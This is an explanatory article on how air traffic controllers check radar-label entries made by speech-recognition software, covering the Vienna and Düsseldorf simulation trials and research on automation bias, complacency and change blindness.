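# Do air traffic controllers notice errors in what software enters for them?

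## How does software fill in a controller's system, and who checks it?

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart mainly by talking to pilots. A controller watches a group of aircraft on a screen and tells each pilot by radio to climb, descend, turn, change speed or follow a certain taxi route. Each such instruction is called a command. The pilot repeats it (the readback), the controller listens for mistakes in the repetition, and the pilot carries it out. Control centers also depend on computers, which hold only the commands that someone has entered. For most of the profession's history, controllers entered each command by hand after saying it.

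Since the 2010s, research groups, notably the German Aerospace Center (DLR), have built software that enters controllers' spoken commands into their system. A value entered this way is called an automatic entry. Speech recognition turns the sound into text, and speech understanding turns the text into a structured command that the system can use. The controller then corrects any errors, and will need to keep doing so for some time. Pinska-Chauvin, Helmke and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring Safety for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Automatic Speech Recognition in Air Traffic Control Environment*, argued that the error rate cannot be zero if the software is to recognize a useful share of commands.

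### What the controller has to write down

Each aircraft on the screen has a radar label beside it, a small block of text showing the flight's callsign and the commands it has been given for altitude, heading and speed. In the simulated Vienna system that Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues describe, the label had nine fields that the controller could click to open a menu of values. Many control towers use electronic flight strips as well, or instead. Each strip replaces the slip of paper on which controllers used to write notes for a flight, and it typically holds the callsign, aircraft type, route and clearances (permissions to proceed).

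Controllers use the entries to remember what they have told each flight to do, and their colleagues use them to find out. Other software uses the entries too. A monitoring tool needs an aircraft's assigned altitude before it can raise an alert when the aircraft flies through it, and tools that predict flight paths and conflicts also need this information. If the value in the label is outdated, such a tool may miss a real deviation or raise an alarm about an aircraft whose pilot is following the controller's instructions.

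*Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding in Air Traffic Management* reports that controllers spend up to a third of their working time on manual inputs. DLRmagazine's *A mutual understanding* described a rule that would require Frankfurt's apron controllers, who direct aircraft on the ground near the terminals, to enter every spoken taxi clearance by mouse or keyboard from 2024. The magazine expected the rule to increase safety, but also workload, and in the worst case to reduce the number of takeoffs and landings.

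### One command, from voice to label

Suppose a controller says "lufthansa two seven victor descend flight level two hundred". Flight level 200 is an altitude of about 20,000 feet.

The software first has to find where the transmission begins and ends. It can use the signal from the button the controller presses to talk. Without that signal, it infers the boundaries from the sound and can put them in the wrong place. Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, in *The HAAWAII Framework for Automatic Speech Understanding of Air Traffic Communication*, give the example of a controller who pauses after the word "taxi" in a taxi instruction. The software then has two fragments, one containing the callsign and the other the route. Their framework checks whether fragments spoken in close succession belong together, and if so, joins them and interprets them again.

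Next, a neural network turns the audio into words. According to DLRmagazine, general-purpose voice assistants recognize only about half the words in rapid, complex instructions, compared with more than 97% for a system that DLR and its partners trained for the Frankfurt apron.

The software then converts the words into a structured command, in this case "DLH27V DESCEND 200 FL". DLH is the written code for Lufthansa, and DESCEND, 200 and FL are the command type, value and unit. The conversion follows an ontology, a shared set of rules for what each phrase means, which 22 partners from 15 European countries agreed on in 2018. Sometimes the software also needs the controller's preceding transmission to interpret a reply. For example, a pilot who answers "one hundred roger" could be confirming a heading or a flight level, depending on what the controller just said.

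Outside information helps most with matching callsigns. The software compares what it has recognized with a list of the aircraft now in the area, taken from surveillance data. If the controller shortens a callsign, the list supplies the full form. Helmke and colleagues found that this information raised the share of correctly recognized commands by more than 20 percentage points. Other checks discard results that make little sense, such as a left turn and a right turn in the same transmission. Some systems also predict which commands are likely in the current traffic, but Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues note that the recognizer normally cannot recognize a command that the prediction left out.

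Finally, the value appears in the label, and the controller compares it with what they said, or remember saying. The pilot hears the controller's instruction but never sees the label, so the aircraft will descend to flight level 200 whatever the software has entered. A wrong entry does harm indirectly, by giving the wrong value to the controller a few minutes later, to a colleague, or to a monitoring tool.

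### How an entry goes wrong

If the recognizer outputs "one hundred" when the controller said "two hundred", the label beside DLH27V shows flight level 100, half the intended altitude. This is the simplest kind of wrong entry, with an incorrect value assigned to the correct aircraft. The software may also produce a command that nobody gave.

Suppose a second flight, DLH27B, is on the same frequency, and the software mistakes "victor" for "bravo". It then enters DLH27V's descent in DLH27B's label. Both labels are now wrong, because DLH27B's shows a command that its pilot never received and DLH27V's lacks one that its pilot is already carrying out. The controller has to find and fix both errors, which takes more than overwriting a number.

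In other cases, the software enters nothing for a spoken command, perhaps because it had too little confidence in its result or because the command fell outside its predictions. The only visible sign of this missing entry is an old value or an empty field on the screen.

An entry can also be correct but late. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues report that in a simulation of Madrid airspace, output appeared after 0.9 seconds when the callsign came at the end of the utterance, but took up to 3.0 seconds when it came at the beginning. Controllers rated the longer delay inadequate. Until the value appears, a late entry looks the same as a missing one, and a busy controller may already be speaking to the next aircraft.

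The same safety assessment lists eight hazards. One is delay, and four concern missed or mistaken callsigns in the speech of the controller or the pilot. The other three are a missed command, a wrong or invented command, and a command shown for the wrong flight. Controllers and safety experts judged the consequences in a workshop. They expected a missed command to interrupt the controller and add work, since the controller would enter it by hand. They worried that if the wrong aircraft was highlighted, the controller might address the next instruction to it and change the path of the wrong flight.

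### Why counting wrong words is not enough

Developers of speech recognition usually report a word error rate. They count the words that the software substituted, dropped or inserted, and divide by the number of words actually spoken. For the controller's purposes the command is the better unit, and here three rates matter:

- The recognition rate is the share of spoken commands that the software gets entirely right.
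- The error rate is the number of wrong commands it outputs, divided by the number spoken.
- The rejection rate is the share of spoken commands for which it outputs nothing.

"Entirely right" is a strict standard. The callsign, command type, value, unit, any qualifier such as "left" or "right", and any condition must all be correct. (Because invented commands count as errors, the three rates need not add up to exactly 100%.)

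In the Vienna simulation, the word error rate was 3.1%. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues call this extremely good, since people transcribing such speech get 4 to 11% of words wrong. The software failed more often on commands. It recognized 92.1% of them and got 2.8% wrong, which leaves about 5% rejected.

One might have expected worse results, because if each of the nine words in the Lufthansa example had an independent 3.1% chance of being wrong, about a quarter of such utterances would contain a mistake. Real errors are not independent, but the larger reason for the gap is that many of them do no damage. A garbled "good morning" changes nothing, and the software can use the list of aircraft to repair a damaged callsign. But a single wrong word can also change a command. In "heading two six zero", as DLRmagazine points out, a "three" in place of the "two" turns west into north, yet the word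 error rate counts that mistake the same as a wrong "good" in "good morning". Even a flawless transcript can yield a wrong command if the software misinterprets it. A low word error rate is therefore good news, but it does not show how many labels are right.

Designers can also reduce errors by making the software withhold every result below a high level of confidence, but rejections then rise. The Madrid prototype took a strict approach, highlighting an aircraft only after it had recognized the complete callsign and found it among the flight plans. It never highlighted a wrong aircraft, but its designers had accepted in advance that it would recognize only 50 to 85% of callsigns. The controllers who tried it wanted it to recognize more, even if it occasionally made a mistake. That preference is understandable, but satisfying it would give the person checking more plausible wrong answers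 to catch.

### Three ways to arrange the check

Under explicit approval, an automatic entry takes effect only after the operator confirms it. For example, "DESCEND 200 FL" would stay in the label as a proposal until the controller clicked on it. The controller has to click for every command, so the software saves less work than intended.

With timed acceptance, the controller doesn't have to click to accept a value. The Vienna system displayed new values in purple, with a check mark the controller could click to accept them. If the controller didn't reject or correct a value within ten seconds, the system accepted it automatically.

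In an act-then-undo system, the entry takes effect without a waiting period, and the operator can reverse or overwrite it. The Frankfurt system comes close to this. DLR's *AI-derived speech understanding in air traffic control* describes it as automatically adjusting an aircraft's planned route based on the controller's spoken instructions.

If the controller does nothing, the software's entries stay out of the system under explicit approval and go in under timed acceptance or act-then-undo, whether they are correct or not. None of the three designs helps by itself when the software misses a command altogether, because there is no entry to approve, accept after a delay, or undo.

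Doing nothing is also hard to interpret afterwards, because under timed acceptance a controller who read the value and agreed with it leaves the same record as one who never looked. It is therefore useful to distinguish uncorrected errors, which are wrong or missing entries that stay in the system, from unnoticed errors, which are the uncorrected errors that the controller did not see. Researchers can count uncorrected errors by comparing the labels with a recording of what the controller said. To count unnoticed errors, they also need some evidence of attention, such as eye tracking or the controller's own account, since a controller may see an error and leave it, perhaps because the next command will replace the value in half a minute.

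### How many errors remain

The arithmetic of the human check is short:

**errors left in the system = errors made by the software × (1 − share the operator corrects)**

"Errors made by the software" includes missing entries as well as wrong ones. Reducing these errors may not improve the labels if controllers then check less carefully. In an invented example, a controller gives 1,000 commands and the software enters 70 of them wrongly or not at all. If the controller corrects 60% of these, 70 × 0.4 = 28 errors remain in the labels. Suppose the developers then halve the software's errors to 35, and the controller, who now sees fewer of them, checks less carefully and corrects only 20%. This again leaves 35 × 0.8 = 28 errors.

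Only data on real controllers can show whether they behave like this. The formula also treats all errors as equally serious and ignores the chance that a controller changes a value that was right. But it does show that the software's accuracy figure means little for safety until somebody has measured the correction share.

### Where such systems were in use in 2026

In 2023 Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues wrote that the industry had not yet deployed the technology. Automatic entry has since moved from research into products, though there is little evidence of its use with live traffic. SESAR JU, the European partnership for air traffic management research, announced that the Heidelberg company EML Speech Technology had licensed DLR's software, with Frankfurt's apron controllers as the first planned users. DLRmagazine reported that the software was due to be in use in the Frankfurt control room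 by 2026 at the latest. It is unclear whether the airport kept to that date.

Suppliers were still demonstrating automatic entry in 2026. The German electronics company Rohde & Schwarz announced live demonstrations at a Lisbon trade fair that May of a product it had developed with DLR, but named no control center already using it. The company's product page, *CERTIUM AI*, advertises direct transfer of spoken commands into radar labels and flight strips. In Airport Industry-News' *How Integrated Voice Will Transform ATC*, an executive of Frequentis, which makes voice systems for control centers, listed automatic entry among the functions his company had tested but not among the features in use. Swiss work was at an earlier stage. In *DLR–Skyguide Cooperation Speech Understanding Results for Skyguide Voice Recordings*, Helmke, Ohneiser and colleagues (2025) used more than 4,000 recorded utterances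 from Zurich to test models trained for Vienna.

Common standards are also unfinished. No standard yet connects voice systems with control systems, according to *VCS-ATC Systems Integration for ATM Information Exchange*, a page from EUROCAE, the European body that writes technical standards for aviation. The target date for drafts is March 31, 2027. A subgroup is writing a shared vocabulary for speech understanding, whose intended uses include automatic entry, but it had published nothing by mid-2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-126 ASRU Ontology*.

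Related uses of speech recognition are easier to find, and reports of them can make automatic entry seem further along than it is. Icelandic controllers had a system in their Reykjavik control room in 2022 for a demonstration that displayed spoken commands and detected readback errors. Singapore's civil aviation authority, CAAS (2026), planned live trials of its own readback checker for later that year. Ryan (2026) reported on December 1, in *Contract Towers to Adopt AI Technology*, that a company that runs airport towers in the United States under government contract plans to make radio transcripts searchable for investigations and training, with no timeline announced. A mistake in such a transcript may waste an investigator's time, but it does not appear in a radar label as the controller's own command. Most evidence on how controllers check entries that do appear there comes from simulators.

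## How many errors did controllers leave in place in the Vienna trial?

The most detailed count comes from a simulation of arrivals at Vienna that DLR and Austro Control, the Austrian air navigation service, ran in the autumn of 2022. When speech recognition software entered the commands and controllers checked them, about 3 errors remained in the radar labels for every 100 commands. When the same controllers entered everything by mouse, between 7 and 12 remained, depending on the published count. Whether the more accurate labels also made the traffic safer depends on which errors disappeared and what the controllers noticed, and the trial measured which errors disappeared much better than it measured what controllers noticed.

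### Twelve controllers and four runs each

*Validating Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Pre-Filling Radar Labels* (Ahrenhold, Helmke and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the trial. Twelve Austro Control controllers, with one to twenty years of experience, came to DLR's simulator in Braunschweig. They guided arriving aircraft to a single runway and spoke over a simulated radio link to people playing the pilots in another room. The scenarios contained no departures, emergencies or runway closures.

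After a training run, each controller worked four 35-minute runs, two with 30 arrivals an hour and two with 42. At each traffic level, controllers had speech support in one run and only the mouse in the other, for a total of 14 hours of simulated traffic under each condition. Seven controllers began with speech support and five without, because one run failed and the team had to repeat it. Since people improve with practice, the researchers adjusted each result for the average difference between first and second runs. The adjustment changed no error count by more than 1.3, but it affected the questionnaire results more.

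The mouse-only runs differed from normal work in Vienna in two ways that matter for the comparison with manual entry. Austro Control designed the trial so that controllers had to enter every command, including some they do not enter at work. The display was also new to them, and some complained about how many clicks it needed.

### Purple for ten seconds

A label normally had three lines, and a fourth appeared when the controller moved the mouse over it. With speech support, a label with purple values also had two buttons. One click on the green button accepted all the purple values in that label, and one click on the yellow button rejected them all. To change a single value, the controller used that field's menu.

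Values turned light green, like the rest of the label, when the controller accepted them or when the system accepted them automatically after ten seconds. After that, color no longer distinguished automatically accepted values from those the controller had checked. Missing entries never had a color to draw attention to them.

The researchers needed to know what each label should have shown. They doubted that a person could listen to the radio, understand every command and check the labels accurately enough, so they transcribed all the transmissions and converted them by hand into structured commands. They played these commands through the label software to produce a correct version of every label at every moment, and a program compared this version with the labels from the trial. The method is a good way to find uncorrected errors and does not depend on what controllers remember, but it does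 not record where they looked.

### From 7.5% to 3.4%

The software got 92.5% of the label commands right and 2.4% wrong, and output nothing for the remaining 5% or so. The figures given earlier, 92.1% right and 2.8% wrong, cover all commands, including those that the labels did not show. These rates include the mouse-only runs, in which the software processed speech but entered nothing. Recognition was marginally better in the runs with speech support, apparently because controllers spoke a little more clearly when they stood to benefit.

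Controllers gave 6,384 label commands in the runs with speech support, and the software failed to enter about 480 of them (7.5%) correctly. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues report that controllers corrected only half of these failures, leaving 219 errors in the labels, or 3.4% of commands. In the formula for errors left in the system, that is roughly 480 × (1 − 0.54) ≈ 220, where 0.54 is the share that controllers corrected.

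The 54% share is less certain than it looks. Controllers picked a new value from a menu only 126 times in the 14 hours, or about once every seven minutes, while the software failed about once every two minutes. This suggests that little more than a quarter of the failures led to a manual entry. The others that disappeared must have done so in some other way. For example, a controller may have repeated an instruction, so that two spoken commands produced the one entry needed. The published counts do not separate such cases from corrections. The 219 also includes some mistakes twice, which causes an error in the opposite direction. "About half" is a fair summary, but a safety calculation should not treat it as a measured constant.

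Controllers corrected a much larger share of the software's errors in some fields than in others. The software missed or garbled 11% of speed commands, about 130, but only 19 speed errors remained by the researchers' revised count. It failed about 110 times with approach clearances and instructions to change radio frequency, and 49 of those errors remained. These entries appeared in the fourth line of the label, which was hidden unless the mouse was over it. They were also the only group in which speech support clearly did worse than manual entry, with 34 missing values against 13. A controller entering such a command by mouse had to open the fourth line anyway, while one relying on the software had to remember to check it. This explanation is only suggestive, because the trial was not designed to test the effect of hiding a field, and about half of the waypoint errors also remained even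 though waypoints were always visible in the third line.

### Most of the gain was in missing entries

Ahrenhold and colleagues list the remaining errors by field, and the counts add up to 219. Of these, 147 were missing values and 72 were values that appeared in a label though the controller had not said them.

This first count included some mistakes twice. If the controller said 250 knots and the label showed 240, the program recorded both a missing 250 and a 240 that the controller never said. The researchers later counted such a mistake once, as a missing value. They also stopped expecting certain entries that made no sense in Vienna, such as a heading given together with clearance for an instrument landing. The table shows both counts.

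| | Mouse only | With speech support |
|---|---|---|
| Label commands given | 6,317 | 6,384 |
| **First count** | | |
| Missing values | 628 | 147 |
| Unspoken values | 108 | 72 |
| Total, as a share of commands | 736 (11.7%) | 219 (3.4%) |
| **Revised count** | | |
| Missing values | 380 | 130 |
| Unspoken values | 65 | 68 |
| Total, as a share of commands | 445 (7.0%) | 198 (3.1%) |

With speech support, the revised count of unspoken values fell only slightly, from 72 to 68. This suggests that few of the remaining errors were wrong numbers in the right field. Most were values that nobody had given that flight at that time. This can happen when the software invents a command, enters a real one in another aircraft's label, or keeps displaying an old value after a later command should have removed it.

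Speech support cut missing values by about two-thirds in the revised count, but the number of unspoken values hardly changed (65 and 68). The revised count counts some wrong numbers as missing values. The first count keeps them separate and is more favorable to speech support, but even there wrong values fell by a third, from 108 to 72, while missing values fell by three-quarters. Speech support mostly kept controllers from forgetting or skipping entries. It did much less to keep false values out of the labels, because it removed human slips but added mistakes of its own.

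### Why the figures for manual entry disagree

Readers of the published papers will find several different figures for manual entry. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues write that 617 of 6,320 commands stayed wrong or missing, and print this as 11.6%. The division actually gives 9.8%. Their percentage does fit the first count, in which 736 errors among 6,317 commands make 11.7%, and rounding of the adjusted counts could explain the last decimal. The 11.6% is therefore the right partner for the 3.4%, and the 617 probably comes from a different stage of the analysis. (The same paper attributes both percentages to heavy traffic, although the counts cover both traffic levels.)

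In their paper on the HAAWAII framework, Helmke and colleagues give 11% for manual entry and 4% with speech support. In their conclusion, Ahrenhold and colleagues give the same figures, which look like loose roundings of the first count. In their abstract, however, they report a reduction by a factor of two, which fits only the revised count of 7.0% against 3.1%.

The revised count is the better measure of the benefit of speech support, but it still includes many commands that controllers were not used to entering. In their everyday system, Vienna's controllers do not enter transitions, which are predefined routes toward the final approach. According to Ahrenhold and colleagues, they do not normally enter the missing headings either. These two command types account for 198 of the 380 missing values in the mouse-only runs. Without them, the error rate is 4.6% for commands entered by mouse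 (234 errors among 5,080 commands) and 2.9% with speech support (150 among 5,201).

The error rate with manual entry was 3.4 times as high as with the software in the first count, 2.3 times as high in the revised count, and 1.6 times as high when commands that controllers habitually skip are excluded. None of these ratios is the only correct one. If an airport wants headings and transitions in its system because other tools need them, software that enters them automatically is a real benefit. But a controller who leaves out a heading because nobody in Vienna enters it has not overlooked anything, so the smallest ratio comes closest to comparing only mistakes.

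### An earlier trial with Düsseldorf traffic

DLR had run a similar comparison in late 2015, with eight German and Austrian controllers handling simulated arrivals at Düsseldorf (Helmke, Ohneiser and colleagues, 2017, *Increasing ATM Efficiency with Assistant Based Speech Recognition*). When controllers handled the whole approach, 12.1% of commands never reached the label with manual entry, compared with 4.9% with speech support. When they handled only the final approach, in denser traffic, the figures were 6.7% and 4.4%.

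The rates varied widely between controllers. When using the mouse in the first scenario, two controllers failed to enter about a quarter of their commands, which accounts for much of the gap between the averages. The medians were closer, at 8.7% and 4.7%. In the final-approach scenario, three of the eight controllers had more missing entries with speech support than without it. The study counted only missing entries, so it cannot show whether false values became more or less common.

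Its main influence on the Vienna trial was the rule for what happens when a controller does nothing. In the preliminary trials, the system rejected a recognized command after 20 seconds unless the controller confirmed it. Most controllers asked for the opposite because the software made so few errors, so in the main trial the system accepted the command after 20 seconds. This meant that an error would be entered if the controller missed it. The Vienna trial kept automatic acceptance and shortened the wait to ten seconds.

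### How much work the software saved

In the Vienna trial, controllers spent about 12,700 seconds choosing values from menus with the mouse during the 14 hours without speech support, a quarter of their working time. With speech support, they spent 405 seconds, a reduction by a factor of 31. *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Radar Label Maintenance Support Increases Safety* (Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, 2023) gives 12,800 seconds for the larger number.

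That factor covers only the time spent clicking, measured from the opening of a menu to the choice of a value. It excludes the time controllers spent reading a purple value and comparing it with what they had said. Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues (2024), in *Safety and Workload Benefits of Automatic Speech Understanding for Radar Label Updates*, later allowed for the time needed to verify the software's output, and the saving fell to a little over one-third. If the starting point is the 12,700 seconds, up to about 8,000 seconds remain for checking, or slightly more than one second per command. Most of the remaining work is therefore checking values, which a controller can skip without any record of the omission.

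Other measures suggest a lighter workload with speech support. In part of each run, controllers could use spare moments for a second task, naming the color in which a color word was displayed (the word "red" in green, for instance). In heavy traffic, they solved an average of 34.2 of these with speech support and 19.9 without it. In medium traffic, they solved 47.8 with it and 34.3 without it. Controllers also rated how busy they were every five minutes on a scale from one to five, and the average rating was 2.63 with speech support and 2.87 without it.

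The longer questionnaires gave weaker results. On NASA's standard workload form, the average rating fell by 0.4 points out of 10. Chance would produce a difference of that size about 16 times in 100 before the adjustment for practice and about 4 times in 100 after it. A separate form on mental effort showed no clear overall change. One of its 15 items covered how hard it was to recognize a mismatch between the available data and the traffic picture, which is close to what a controller does when checking a label. Controllers rated this as slightly harder with speech support, by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. With so few people and so many questions, this could easily be chance, but it is the only rating that bears directly on how hard it is to spot errors.

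### Trust and situation awareness

Controllers reported somewhat better situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what the traffic was doing and would do next. Their ratings improved by an average of about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. In particular, they felt less likely to forget something important, such as entering a command. In a further set of ratings reported by Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues, controllers rated their situation awareness with the software at 8.9 out of 10. They gave an average rating of 3 for whether the software increased the potential for human error, where 10 was the worst score.

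Controllers' trust rose by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when they had speech support. They found the system more useful and more understandable, and they felt more confident working with it, but they did not rate it as clearly more reliable or more accurate. The increase was concentrated in heavy traffic, when controllers probably had the least time to check the software. It reached 1.1 points there, while in medium traffic it was too small to distinguish from chance. Ahrenhold and colleagues suggest that controllers with less time had less opportunity to develop doubts.

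Ahrenhold and colleagues planned to use the questionnaires and recorded data to study the consequences of trusting the software too much or too little, but they did not fully answer this question. The questionnaires show how much controllers trusted the system, but detecting excessive trust requires comparing trust with performance. For example, the researchers could have checked whether the controllers with the highest trust scores left the most errors in place. The published results include no such analysis, and with twelve people it would have been hard to draw firm conclusions from one.

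### Did safety rise?

Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues conclude that speech support increases safety when controller and software work as a team. They base this mainly on the labels, and the label results support it. Every version of the count shows fewer errors with speech support, and the overall difference is far too large to be due to chance. The spare capacity that controllers showed on the second task would also be valuable in an emergency, although the trial did not include one.

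Errors differ in seriousness. A colleague who sees an empty field knows that something is missing, but has no reason to question a plausible false altitude. The difference is not absolute, because a missing entry often leaves the previous value on display, and an outdated altitude can mislead as badly as an invented one. Still, it makes sense to give unspoken values more weight. If one unspoken value counts as much as ten missing values, manual entry scores 380 + 650 = 1,030 points and entry with speech support scores 130 + 680 = 810. The total with speech support is still lower, but only by about a fifth, whereas without the weighting it is less than half the total for manual entry. For altitudes, missing values fell from 58 to 19 with speech support, while unspoken ones rose from 11 to 15.

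Ahrenhold and colleagues add that other tools, such as conflict alerts and warnings about aircraft that leave their cleared level, would prevent any critical event. This claim is too strong, because some of these tools rely on the same entries, so a false value can make their output wrong too.

The trial was also limited by its length, as each controller used the software for 70 minutes, plus some training, in a laboratory where everyone knew that it was being tested. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that they did no long-term assessment. After months of mostly correct entries, controllers might check less carefully, but familiarity with the display should also make errors easier to find. DLR's own claims have become more cautious. In the 2023 conference paper, which had safety gains in its title, Helmke and colleagues called such systems reliable enough for control rooms. In the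 abstract of the 2024 journal article, Helmke and colleagues conclude that the technology "could potentially improve safety."

The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody knows how many of the 219 uncorrected errors went unnoticed. Making errors more conspicuous would help only controllers who had not seen them. Those who saw an error and let it stand may need a quicker way to fix it, or nothing at all. Ahrenhold and colleagues propose using eye tracking to check whether a controller has looked at a new value, with a sound or visual cue if that does not happen in time. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues also want research to focus on directing controllers' attention to suspect entries, and expect less from raising the recognition rate from 92.5% to 95%.

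## Why can an operator look at a wrong entry and miss it?

In the Vienna trial, many of the false values that controllers left in the labels were plainly visible on the screen. Psychologists have studied such lapses for decades, mostly with students and pilots in simulators. Their experiments show that an operator may never look at the value, may look at it without taking it in, or may see that it conflicts with other evidence and accept it anyway.

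### Where the eyes go

People see fine print clearly only near the center of their gaze, so a controller has to read labels a few at a time. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his collaborators developed the SEEV model to predict how pilots divide their looking among the parts of a cockpit. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, describe the four influences that give the model its name:

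- Salience is how strongly a place stands out from its background.
- Effort is the work of moving attention there, which grows with distance.
- Expectancy is how often the viewer expects something to happen there.
- Value is the priority of the task that the place serves, multiplied by the relevance of an event there to that task.

The model adds these up with different weights, and effort counts against looking:

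**pull of a location = s × salience − f × effort + x × expectancy + v × value**

The small letters are the weights. Wickens and Sebok report that in a study of pilots in a simulated Boeing 747 cockpit, the model's predictions correlated at 0.85 with how the pilots divided their attention (1 would be a perfect match).

The Vienna software got 2.4% of label commands wrong. Controllers gave about 456 of these commands an hour, so a wrong value appeared roughly every five and a half minutes. The model suggests that controllers would look at the labels often, because the values change constantly and matter for the work. But a controller who expects a change does not necessarily expect an error. About 39 out of 40 new values are correct, so a controller who looks at a label to check it can easily end up just reading the altitude.

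Callsign errors should be harder to find. Suppose again that the software enters DLH27V's descent in DLH27B's label. The controller has just spoken to DLH27V and is probably looking near it, where nothing has changed. The wrong value is elsewhere on the screen, beside an aircraft for which the controller expects no new entry, and its purple color is the only cue to look there.

Applying this to labels is an inference from cockpit research. *Evaluation of the SEEV Model of Visual Attention Allocation in ATC Applications* (Schriver and Rantanen, 2007) points out that researchers have modeled controllers' attention far less than pilots'. It names uncertainty, time pressure and workload as the main difficulties in applying the SEEV model to controllers.

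### Changes nobody saw happen

A change in front of a viewer usually attracts attention because something flickers or moves. A viewer who is looking elsewhere sees only the new state afterward and has to remember the old one to detect the change. Failing to see a visible change for this reason is called change blindness. According to Wickens and colleagues, people are poor at noticing changes that are unexpected, inconspicuous and away from the center of gaze.

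Wickens and colleagues pooled 25 studies from realistic flight simulators to find out how often pilots miss such events. The events included an aircraft on the runway, a radio tower in the flight path and a warning light on the instrument panel. Pilots missed 32% of them on average. They missed 50% of events outside the window when these were the first surprise of the experiment, but only 23% once an earlier event had put them on guard.

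Rarity therefore seems to matter, though the comparison exaggerates its effect. Studies of pilots' first surprise more often used a display that drew the flight path as a highway in the sky. This display held pilots' attention inside the cockpit, and they missed 55% of surprising outside events with it and 33% without it. For events on the instruments, the miss rate was 41% whether or not pilots had already experienced a surprise.

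Controllers who use speech recognition know that it makes mistakes and meet one every few minutes, so they resemble the pilots who were already on their guard. This is only mildly encouraging, because a radar label is more like an instrument panel than a runway, and the earlier surprise made no difference to what pilots noticed on the panel.

Wickens and colleagues also extended SEEV to predict whether a person notices an event. Their simulated eye moves twice a second, and an event counts as missed if the eye doesn't reach it within 7.5 seconds. The predicted miss rates were within 14 percentage points of the observed ones in all six conditions they compared. The 7.5-second limit is the value that best fitted earlier cockpit data, so it isn't a rule for designing labels. Still, the Vienna system showed new values in purple for ten seconds, which gave controllers only slightly longer to notice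 them.

### Checking less when other work competes

Complacency experiments test how people supervise a machine that is usually right. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that such supervision deteriorates. Forty people worked on a simple flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed.

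For some participants the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the first group was catching substantially fewer of the routine's failures than the second. When monitoring was the only task, however, people caught the failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

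The second result matters most for controllers, who almost always have other work to do while checking labels. It is also evidence against attributing complacency to laziness or boredom, since the people with the least to do checked best. *A Connectionist Model of Complacency and Adaptive Recovery under Automation* (2000) provides further evidence. It describes a computer simulation, built from simple connected units, that reproduces both the basic effect and the benefit of changing reliability, even though it can't be lazy or bored.

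Distraction is prominent in real incidents too. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 incidents that people in aviation reported between 1986 and 1992. The most common failure of awareness was that somebody did not monitor available information, most often because another task distracted them. Gawron's example is the Eastern Air Lines jet that crashed near Miami in December 1972. Its autopilot had disengaged unintentionally, and the crew missed both that and a low-altitude alert.

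People also differ in how well they monitor automation. In an experiment by Prinzel and colleagues that Gawron describes, 40 students filled in a questionnaire on their attitudes to automation. Those who scored high for complacency did worse at monitoring an automated system, but they also did worse at a manual steering task, which suggests they weren't neglecting the automation to concentrate on steering.

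### Following the software against the evidence

Researchers divide the errors caused by automation bias into two kinds. In an omission error, the operator fails to act because the automation gave no prompt. A controller who overlooks a missing entry makes something like this error. In a commission error, the operator follows a wrong prompt, and a controller who lets a false altitude stand does something similar.

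Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999, and Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights in which they kept a symbol on a moving target, watched gauges and reported waypoints. Half of them had an automated aid that told them which button to press and when. These students knew that the aid could err and that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid missed a prompt six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

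The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it did not announce, while those without an aid missed 0.18 (3%). The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

The students who used the aid thought it had announced about 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. They followed it even though they underestimated its accuracy, so too much faith in its accuracy does not explain their errors. Errors of both kinds were more common among students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task.

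Professional pilots can also act on wrong information from a computer. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports on simulated flights in which a cockpit system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down, yet they said in a questionnaire afterwards that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

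Wrong output also seems to do more harm than missing output. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) let people get used to a perfect aid in a simulated process-control task, then either removed its advice or made it wrong. Wrong advice reduced the accuracy of their diagnoses much more than missing advice did. This supports giving false values more weight than missing ones. However, people who depend on advice will probably notice when none arrives, whereas a controller sees no gap on the screen when the software skips one command among hundreds. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) further examines how the type of error matters, using a simulated drone task.

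The comparison between these aids and automatic entry is also imperfect because the students could have checked a gauge, which would have shown the correct information for as long as the event lasted. Controllers have to rely on their memory of what they said a few seconds ago. They start with better knowledge than the students had because they don't need to look anything up, but that knowledge fades while the next aircraft calls.

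### Looking without taking it in

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that many people who followed wrong advice had checked it. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft and find the cause of any faults. Fourteen worked alone, and 42 had an aid that diagnosed the faults. After 18 correct diagnoses in the main experiment, the aid gave a wrong one.

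Eighteen of the 42 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. Students had to click on each instrument reading to see it, so the researchers knew which ones each student had opened. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to refute the diagnosis, and the readings contradicted it unequivocally.

Students who caught the aid's mistake spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it moved on at their usual pace, as though the readings had confirmed the diagnosis.

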